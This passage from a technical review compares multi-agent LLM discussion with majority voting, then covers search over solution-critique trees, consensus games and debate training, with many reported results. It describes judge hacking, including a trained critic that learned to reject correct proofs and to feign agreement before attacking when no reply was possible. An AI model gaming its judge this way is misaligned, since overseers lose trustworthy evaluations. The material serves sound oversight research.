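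*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, two rounds of Du-style discussion 73.8%, and a vote among the five initial answers 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Voting scored higher with both models, even though it used fewer answers. But Qwen's entire gap between voting and discussion comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both average about 73%.

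Marking errors may have inflated some of the earlier gains. When Choi and colleagues extracted the final GSM8K answers with Du's method, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When they asked agents to put the answer in a fixed format, which a program can find more reliably, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. The older method had marked many correct answers as wrong because it failed to find them in the text.

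### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. When an agent sees the group's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

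Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average three of the five answer correctly, and then

expected belief after one round = (3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 60%

If four are right, everyone's belief rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets.

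Discussion can make the final vote slightly less accurate. In this example, an immediate vote is right 68.3% of the time, while a vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7%. The agents have all updated on the same answers, which may be mostly right or mostly wrong by chance, so their errors are no longer independent.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. The condition can fail if each agent reads only some of the others, or if the agents are different models. With different models, the group's pooled belief still stays constant on average if every agent reads all the others and all start with the same total weight.

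A more important assumption is that agents only count answers and never check the reasoning behind them. One of Du's examples does not fit this assumption. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT answered that the download takes 120 minutes in total and Google's Bard answered 100, so a vote between them could not have produced the right answer, 160. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT noticed that the whole file had to be downloaded again and corrected its answer to 160.

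The theorem therefore describes agents who treat each other's answers as votes, and only experiments can show whether real models do. In Choi's experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed between rounds on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. On formal logic, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. The published round-by-round figures also seem to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, they start at 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for a single agent, so reading the other answers appears to have lowered accuracy sharply right away, which the theorem does not predict either.

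Choi and colleagues then tried to steer agents towards correct answers. Having agents keep any correct answer raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% after five rounds, but this requires knowing the correct answer in advance. As a practical alternative, they had agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. With two or three rounds, this brought Qwen's average to about 76%, just below the plain vote.

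### Comparisons at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the most extensive test at equal compute, covering 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compared a three-round discussion among three agents against a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One agent | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
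| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Discussion clearly beat a single agent on three of the four tasks, but it never significantly beat the vote, and on CommonsenseQA it was significantly worse. The comparison favours discussion, because Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers rather than the number of tokens processed. Discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens because agents reread each other's answers every round.

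Discussion raised the share of correct claims in biographies only from 54.6% to 55.6%, whereas Du had found a gain of almost eight points. The two papers score biographies differently, so this is not a direct replication.

Agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, so individual accuracy improved, contrary to the martingale model. But agents can improve without understanding anyone's argument. If three agents who are each right 60% of the time all adopt the majority's answer, each will be right 64.8% of the time, but the group will be no more accurate than if it had voted at the start. Adopting the majority's answer would also explain why nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed level through five rounds.

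Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make discussion look worse than it is. Some models wrote so much that the transcript filled the space available for their input and output, and they then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, discussion scored 1.84 points lower than the vote before the researchers fixed the fault and 0.06 points lower afterwards.

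Reading the other agents' answers also added little in other comparisons. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents on a hard version of MMLU either discussed their answers or revised them alone, and those working alone did as well or better with all three models tested. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

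*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five discussion methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method significantly beat a single model told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. With GPT-4o-mini, Du's method scored 74.7% on MMLU, compared with 80.7% for one step-by-step answer and 82.1% for a vote among several. It beat the vote on MATH, 75.4% to 74.0%. The discussion methods usually beat a model given only the question, so some earlier gains may reflect a weak baseline.

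*RedDebate* (2025) reports a better result for discussion on safety. Agents that discussed their responses to harmful requests made fewer errors than agents that criticised their own, using the same number of output tokens. The experiment did not compare discussion with voting, which is harder to apply to free-form responses. Discussion may be more useful for free-form tasks than for questions with a single short answer, but there is much less evidence on free-form tasks.

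### When most of the group is wrong

Neither voting nor discussion helps if most agents make the same mistake. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that groups often converge on the majority's opinion even when it is a common misconception. In that work, experimenters showed a model 11 responses to a question, controlling how many gave a particular answer, and then asked it the same question. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. A mathematical analysis in the same work predicts that, with enough similar responses, the repeated answer outweighs both the dissenting responses and the question itself.

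Adding more agents is unlikely to solve this, because models learn from much of the same data and so tend to share misconceptions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that the whole group will abruptly adopt a bias once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

The work on misconceptions also tested three remedies together. Before each new round, the experimenters kept the responses that differed most from one another, kept those most relevant to the question, and had a model list the errors in a response and correct them. With GPT-3.5, a single agent scored 73% on MMLU, while six copies scored 74% after ten rounds of ordinary discussion and 79% with the remedies. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding scores were 61%, 63% and 69%. With Mistral 7B, discussion with the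 remedies was no more accurate on MMLU than a single agent.

These remedies make a minority's answer more visible, but correcting responses takes additional model calls, and the main results do not include a vote that uses the same number of calls. The selection also relies on a numerical measure of text similarity, which works poorly for arithmetic because it scores almost all calculations as similar.

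### Mixing different models

Different models might make different mistakes and so be able to correct more of each other's errors. Zhang and colleagues let agents draw on several models at random and report that this improved every discussion method they tried. In a small test by Du and colleagues, ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 GSM8K problems, Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

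Ferreira and colleagues asked whether the benefit comes from discussion or just from having several models. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's discussion with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Voting did better, averaging 89.4% against 88.4% for discussion. The difference was small but significant, and it also appeared on a second set of problems. Teams of four models showed no clear difference between discussion and voting.

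Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Some weak teams also beat their best member by at least ten points on knowledge questions. But in those cases voting gained more on average than discussion did, 16.4 points compared with 13.5. Zhang's result is compatible with this, because it compares discussion among different models with discussion among identical ones and does not show that the different models had to talk to each other.

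Mixing models can also lower accuracy when one is much weaker. In the experiments on misconceptions, ordinary discussion among three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of Mistral 7B scored 69% on MMLU, below the 73% that GPT-3.5 reached alone. Ferreira's results also depended mainly on the members' ability, ranging from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to create variety, but the evidence for it is mixed. Du and colleagues raised accuracy on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2% by having agents act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Ferreira and colleagues found that more eccentric characters lowered accuracy. The largest loss, 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, occurred when the three characters were nearly identical, so the role-playing seems to have caused it rather than the variety.

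### Training models to judge each other's reasoning

A model trained to solve problems alone has had little practice at comparing conflicting solutions. To address this, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL) in *Learning from Self-Debate*. SDRL is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from automatically checking the model's answer against the correct one.

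For each mathematics problem, the model first writes eight solutions. In the better of two versions, it then sees two of them in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model weighs them and writes a new solution. It gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one in both rounds.

The method is based on an extension of the martingale model. Besides counting the group's answers, an agent now adds weight according to its own assessment of the arguments. In the earlier example, suppose this assessment is worth 5 points of weight. If the agent gives 3 of them to the right answer, its expected belief stays at 60%. If it gives 4, then

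expected belief = (3 + 3 + 4) / (5 + 5 + 5) = 67%

Discussion improves the average belief only if agents can tell good arguments from bad ones better than they could by relying on their current beliefs. Each further round has less effect because it adds the same assessment to a larger total. The agents also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose in the early rounds and then declined.

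Groups of five agents answered four sets of competition problems (MATH500, AMC 2023, and AIME 2024 and 2025). The table gives the average accuracy for the better version of SDRL.

| Model | Training | Vote among first answers | After one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary RLVR | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary RLVR | 52.8% | 52.9% |
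| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary RLVR | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Discussion improved on the vote by almost nothing after ordinary training, much as in Choi's experiments, but by 1.7 to 4.9 points after SDRL. The SDRL-trained models therefore seem to do more than count answers, and the martingale result is not a permanent limit on discussion.

However, the discussion uses ten answers and the vote only five. Liu and colleagues also report votes among 32 answers on three of the problem sets. With the largest model, this vote was right 93.6% of the time on AMC 2023, compared with 88.0% for discussion. The figures were 43.4% and 37.9% on AIME 2024, and 34.4% and 32.2% on AIME 2025. A vote among ten answers would score somewhere between the votes among five and 32, as discussion does on all three sets. It is therefore unclear whether the trained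 agents would beat such a vote.

### Relevance to debate before a judge

The martingale argument does not apply to a judged debate with one debater on each side. Counting the debaters' answers always gives a tie, so a judge can improve only by using what the debaters say. The judges in Khan's experiments did improve, though largely because of the debaters' quotations.

Judged debate, like group discussion, requires several model outputs, so someone who trusts the models and only wants the right answer should compare it with a vote among the same number of independent answers. Few of the judged experiments include this baseline. The panels of judges in Carro's study similarly gained little from deliberating after they had read a debate.

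Conformity matters most in debates where the critic is allowed to agree with the proposer, because the critic may accept a shared mistake and leave the judge with no objection to consider. Du and colleagues found that their agents were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to better final answers.

A vote also cannot replace a judge when the models may be deceptive. If a model has learned to give a false answer, all its copies will give that answer every time, and discussion does not reward any of them for exposing it. Judged debate is meant to reward models for exposing false answers, but experiments in which every agent is trying to be right cannot show whether this works.

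## Choosing arguments and answers by search

Search is an alternative to a majority vote when a judge can score answers. It generates many possible answers and many possible replies to each, then picks the answer that scores best after its strongest reply. The players in the 2018 MNIST experiment chose their pixels in a similar way. Search uses an already trained model and doesn't change it.

In this invented example, a judge gives each of two solutions a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

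| Solution | Score alone | Score after its strongest critique |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The judge alone picks the wrong solution. The minimax rule assumes that the critic will choose the most damaging critique, and picks the solution with the highest score that remains:

chosen solution = the *a* that maximises min*_c* *J*(*a*, *c*)

Here *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after critique *c*. The minimum score is 0.2 for the wrong solution and 0.5 for the right one, so minimax picks the right one. The judge is now undecided about that solution, but the choice depends only on which score is higher.

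Khan's best-of-N debaters looked only one move ahead, and that experiment measured judge accuracy. Whether search leads to better answers is a separate question.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by building the whole tree for each question:

1. A proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. A critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
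3. In the longest version, the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker judge reads each resulting exchange and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)), where the two probabilities are those the judge model assigns to the two words.

The researchers then simulate players who select more or less strongly from this tree. Each player uses best-of-*n* on random draws from the tree. If a pool has *N* options and the best has rank *N*, the chance of choosing the option with rank *r* is

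(*r*/*N*)*ⁿ* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)*ⁿ*

With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* = 1, 18% when *n* = 10 and 33% when *n* = 20. The formula gives these chances exactly, so the researchers can vary the pressure on each player without generating more solutions.

For each solution, best-of-*m* first shifts weight towards the critiques that lower the judge's score most, and the weighted average score becomes the solution's value. Best-of-*n* then selects among the solutions by these values, and this selection determines the answer accuracy.

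The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning turned off to save money, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The team also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, the first edition of ARC-AGI, and miniF2F-Lean, a set of theorems to prove in Lean. The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, so that selecting among answers could improve the results.

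One question took about 52,500 debater calls and cost roughly $500, plus $3 for the judge. At that price, running all 28 questions with one debater model would cost about $14,000.

### When selection helps and when it misleads

On LiveCodeBench, when solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, the judge approved more of the selected solutions as *n* rose, but fewer of them were correct. This is judge hacking without any training, because the selection itself favours wrong programs that look right. On ARC-AGI, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

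| Domain | Selecting by the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well | Compared with more thinking by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further | Debate is better |
| ARC-AGI | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy rises further | Debate is better |
| Lean proofs | Some judge hacking | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | More thinking is better |

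The last column shows a test of whether debate helps only because it uses more text. The team let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. This improved its solutions in all three domains, but debate still did better on code and ARC-AGI.

On Lean proofs, the rebuttal raised the judge's approval of the selected proofs, but fewer of them were correct, so it must have helped wrong proofs more than right ones. The judge could not run Lean and had to assess from memory whether a cited theorem existed or a command would work. That may have made a confident defence particularly hard to check, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

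The gains on the other two domains contrast with an earlier finding by Elasky and colleagues that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's verdicts. But they measured how well a judge classified given solutions, while the tree determines which of 50 solutions ranks first. A rebuttal that changes few verdicts could still change the ranking.

Unlike Elasky's critic, this one was also told to attack every solution and never concede. That could make a judge reject many correct solutions, but selection can still work if the attacks make the judge even more likely to reject wrong ones.

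The published comparisons do not include a majority vote among the 50 solutions. Such a vote would be a useful baseline on ARC-AGI, where two answers match if their grids are identical.

### A stronger critic made no measurable difference

Selecting the critic's arguments more strictly changed answer accuracy by no more than the margin of error, and an ordinary prompted critic did about as well, even though the theory of debate relies on a strong opponent.

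In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques made the scores less noisy and helped a lot. Searching the same critiques for the most damaging one added very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included rebuttals.

To see how this happens in the invented example, suppose each solution also has two weaker critiques, which leave the wrong solution at 0.8 and 0.5 and the right one at 0.7 and 0.6. Across all three critiques, the wrong solution averages 0.5 and the right one 0.6, so averaging picks the same solution as minimax. A single randomly chosen critique per solution would often be less reliable, because the wrong solution could get its weakest critique and score 0.8. The finding that an ordinary critic is enough therefore does not mean that one critique per solution is enough.

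Two programming problems show what a stronger critique can and can't add. The first concerns a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. Someone starts at the centre, moves at random to a neighbouring point and paints each point they reach. The task is to find the expected number of moves until every point has paint. The proposer guessed the formula

*N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1)

because it gave the right answer for the one example it had checked. A weak critique tried several small cases, decided that the formula matched them all "accidentally", and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique tried two arms of length 1. It said that the right answer was 4 whereas the formula gave 6, and the judge's score fell to zero.

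The critic is right that the formula is wrong, but its own answer is wrong too. The first move paints one end. Every two moves after that have a 50% chance of reaching the other end, so reaching it takes four more moves on average, and the correct answer is 5. The critique led the judge to the correct verdict with a false calculation. A judge that accepts such a calculation might also accept one against a correct program, so the most damaging critique may not always be the most accurate.

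In the second problem, a program looked for the cheapest combination of machines by repeatedly discarding part of the range. This works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises. The critic correctly objected that rounding could break this pattern, but the program gave the right answer on every example the critic tried. Selecting a stronger critic lowered accuracy on this question. It raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, apparently because the stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample.

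The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Stronger selection puts more weight on a few critiques, so the estimates get noisier as the expected effect grows. The proposer may have faced too little pressure for a better critic to matter. If solutions that survive an ordinary critic are usually right, a stronger critic has few mistakes left to catch.

### What the tree cannot test

The sample is small, with only ten questions on code, and the team did not test how much the results depended on the debaters' prompts. They did repeat the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The general pattern was the same, with a larger gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI.

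The judge had to answer in one word, which gives a precise score but leaves the judge no room to check the arguments. On LiveCodeBench, the team also let the judge reason first and sampled eight verdicts per exchange. Eight verdicts allow only nine scores, from 0/8 to 8/8, so many solutions would tie. Selection by the judge alone became more accurate, but the conclusions about critics and rebuttals stayed the same.

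Switching off the debaters' reasoning probably weakened the critics. They often claimed several flaws, rejected those claims as mistaken, and only then found a real flaw. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could check its claims privately might be more convincing.

Cost limits the depth of the debate because each new round multiplies the number of calls. Another round with 20 replies would bring the total to about a million calls and the cost to roughly $10,000 per question. Monte Carlo tree search would explore only promising branches, but the researchers could no longer vary each player's selection pressure on one fixed tree.

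More importantly, the search draws fifty separate samples for each question, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. A model in training could find a phrase or style that fools the judge on every question and use it more and more, and the search cannot show how quickly such a habit would spread. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the players.

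Arcadia Alignment regards success in the tree as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work. It may not be necessary, however, because selection can only choose among critiques the model already writes, while training might teach it to find counterexamples that none of the 50 samples contains.

### Searching for agreement instead of arguments

Some earlier methods also borrow from game theory but involve no written arguments. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a model can contradict itself. When asked where Barack Obama was born, it may give "Chicago" the highest probability. When shown each option and asked whether it is correct, it may rate "Honolulu" most likely to be correct.

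The Consensus Game turns these two ways of asking into two players. A coin flip determines whether the generator is instructed to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and the generator picks one from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they cooperate, unlike debaters.

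Agreement alone does not lead them to the truth. The players would also score perfectly if the generator used "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect, and the discriminator read the answers that way. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities:

payoff = chance of a right guess − λ × distance from the original probabilities

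The players adjust their probabilities over 5,000 rounds. In each round, a player moves towards the answers the other has favoured on average so far, while still taking its original probabilities into account. This takes about 0.2 seconds with a short list of options.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Chicago and Honolulu are the only options. When asked for a correct answer, the generator gives Honolulu a probability of 40%, while the discriminator gives it an 80% chance of being correct. With the published settings, both end up above 98% for Honolulu, because the discriminator favored Honolulu more strongly than the generator favored Chicago. If the stronger preference had been for Chicago, both would have ended up favoring Chicago.

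*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) presents the Bayesian Decoding Game, which changes the rules of the Consensus Game. Each player responds to the other's latest probabilities instead of the average of all earlier ones, and both lose points when their confidence differs. In one example, the players agreed within about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 in the Consensus Game. A second stage combines the correctness score with a measure of how clear an answer is, to flag plausible but unreliable answers.

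Both papers used LLaMA models from 2023. The table gives accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (grade-school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), and RACE-High (reading questions from high-school English exams).

| Test and model size | Most probable answer | Contrast with "incorrect" prompt, no game | Consensus Game | Bayesian Decoding Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4% | 30.5% | 39.9% | 40.5% |
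| MMLU, 13B | 41.7% | 41.7% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9% | 59.3% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.3% |

The third column shows a simpler method, without a game, that favours answers to which the model assigns a higher probability after the prompt "Answer:" than after "Incorrect Answer:". On ARC-Challenge and RACE-High, this method achieves most of the Consensus Game's improvement. On MMLU with the smaller model, asking whether each option was correct scored 40.4%, slightly more than the Consensus Game.

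On GSM8K, the larger model scored 22.5% with a majority vote among 20 solutions, 23.0% with the Consensus Game and 22.7% with the Bayesian version. Those differences are too small to show an advantage over voting.

The Consensus Game gave almost no benefit in a later test with newer models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied it to three models with about seven billion parameters and took a majority vote of their answers. The game scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge and 59.7% on MMLU, compared with 77.0% and 60.0% when each model chose its most probable answer. The earlier gains may therefore have depended on how poorly the older models answered when asked directly.

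Chen and colleagues argue that the Consensus Game can reward a discriminator for endorsing the generator's mistake. In their own method, several discriminators assess the same answers and earn rewards by comparison with one another. For each pair, the reward uses

(both approve × both reject) − (only the first approves × only the second approves)

where each term is a number of answers. If two discriminators approve all four answers in a set, they always agree but score 4 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. If they both approve the same two and reject the other two, they score 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. Blanket approval therefore earns nothing.

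This method scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge and 70.7% on MMLU. The best of the three models scored 82.9% and 62.7% when it assessed the options alone, so part of the gain over the original vote came from the weaker models moving closer to the best one. The proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent given the correct answer, and the formula treats a shared mistake the same as shared knowledge.

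Another recent method searches within a single text. In *Nash Equilibrium Text*, Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) treat each token as a player and keep replacing tokens until no single replacement would be noticeably more probable in its position. In their example, "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain" becomes a sentence about Madrid, to which the model assigns 1.26 times the probability. The method helped small fill-in-the-blank models match reference answers more closely, although every model also received the reference answer's length. Jafari and colleagues note that a more probable text is not necessarily correct.

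These methods can correct a model that has the right answer available but doesn't choose it consistently. They have no step for finding counterexamples or exposing false claims. Zhang and colleagues say their game can fix errors caused by inconsistency but not those caused by poor reasoning.

### Searching for what persuades an audience

Search can also make a debater more persuasive without making anyone's answers more accurate. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built TreeDebater for competitive debates with time limits. Before the debate, it generates possible objections to each claim, replies to those objections, and so on. It then rates each claim by a rule similar to minimax:

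strength = own score − γ × strength of the strongest reply

The factor γ gives less weight to later replies, since a debater may not pursue them. In an invented example with γ = 0.8, a claim scores 0.8, the strongest objection 0.6 and the best answer to that objection 0.5. The objection's strength is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. Without that answer, the claim's strength would be 0.32. During the debate, a second tree records which claims the opponent has attacked, and a simulated audience suggests revisions.

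People watched full debates between TreeDebater and an earlier system, and voted before and after each debate. In comparisons of how much each system shifted opinions, TreeDebater won 46% and its opponent won 13% when both used Gemini 2.0 Flash. When both used DeepSeek-V3, TreeDebater won 40% and its opponent won 30%. The samples were small, with four motions for Gemini, seven for DeepSeek and three participants per debate.

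None of these evaluations measured truthfulness. Wang and colleagues say that competitive debate has no correct answer and that the winner is whoever sways the audience. Each system argued both sides of every motion, so TreeDebater's advantage can't have come from defending the better-supported position. In four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won regardless of which system argued for it, probably because the participants already favored that side.

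## Training models to win debates

Training a model to win debates changes the model, so whatever won its earlier debates becomes more common in later ones, including any trick that fooled the judge. Search only selects among outputs that the model already produces.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In self-play, copies of the same model argue against each other. The judge's verdict gives each copy a score, and reinforcement learning makes outputs with higher scores more likely. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, calculated the score from the probabilities that a judge model gave to the two answers:

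reward for debater A = log *p*(A) − log *p*(B)

Debater B's reward is the negative of debater A's. If the judge gives A's answer a probability of 80%, A gains log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and B loses 1.39. If the judge is undecided, both get zero. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so a developer could apply it to questions whose answers nobody can check.

When the experimenter assigns the sides, training can only teach the model to argue better, and the natural measure of success is judge accuracy. In a proposer-critic debate, the model writes its own solution, so training can also make the solution right more often. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind researchers say they would deploy the model with only the proposer's first response, dropping the critic, the judge and any later turns. Users would see only that response, so answer accuracy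 matters more than judge accuracy.

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful for training. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and a strict judge approves 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 57.5% of the time. But training typically compares several attempts at the same problem, and the right attempts still receive higher rewards on average than the wrong ones, so the model can keep improving.

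### Early training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan trained models based on Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions about stories that the judge could not read. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the opponent's. The judge was trained at the same time to predict the right answer from the arguments. Training used 1,586 questions, and testing used 500 others.

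The debaters became more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling made them even more persuasive. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A judge that trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%.

The arguments therefore helped, but the gain of 4.6 points is weak evidence about the effect of training the debaters. Each version of the judge faced the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge with the correct answers. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy.

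Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find such a link a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were versions of Llama3-8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, again without access to the story. The unmodified judge agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers trained it on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and Khan, then kept it fixed.

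The debaters began by imitating transcripts from those experiments. Next came a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs. At each of its turns, a debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end became the speech's reward, *r*. The method then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

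1 / (1 + *e*^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the two speeches lead to confidences of 70% and 50%, the target is 80%. Ordinary DPO would use only the fact that the first speech did better.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge was no more accurate with them.

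The researchers then compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over all versions of the models.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant with an assigned answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy, with both cases shown together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate beats ordinary consultancy by nine points, and seven of those points remain when neither side answers the other. The other two may not come from refutation either. The consultants had trained without an opponent, so they may have learned worse habits, and one-round debates were as accurate as two-round debates.

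The debaters and consultants learned different habits. After DPO, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (correlation 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on the trained judge in particular, while the debaters learned to supply evidence that also convinced a different judge.

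### A critic that learned to reject correct solutions

In both QuALITY experiments, the debaters argued for answers that someone else had picked, so training could not improve the answers themselves. Two projects in 2026 let the model write its own solutions to mathematics problems, and one of them ran into severe judge hacking.

That project used the harder problems in MATH. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the short version of the debate, the critic spoke once after the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

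The researchers compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. In consultancy, which they expected to do worst, the judge rewarded the solution without hearing a critic. RLVR, which they expected to do best, rewarded the solution if its answer was correct. Answer accuracy rose in every run, and with the Llama judge both versions of debate ended between consultancy and RLVR. When Qwen judged its own debates, the methods did about equally well, probably because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

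Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the long version dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by calling a correct proof incomplete. It also learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

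The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, with no extra reward for honesty, and it speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

As explained earlier, accuracy can rise under such a judge as long as right solutions still do slightly better than wrong ones. But the evidence that debate caused the improvement is weak. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one, so the result does not show whether training the critic helped.

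### Training a Gemini model against a weaker judge

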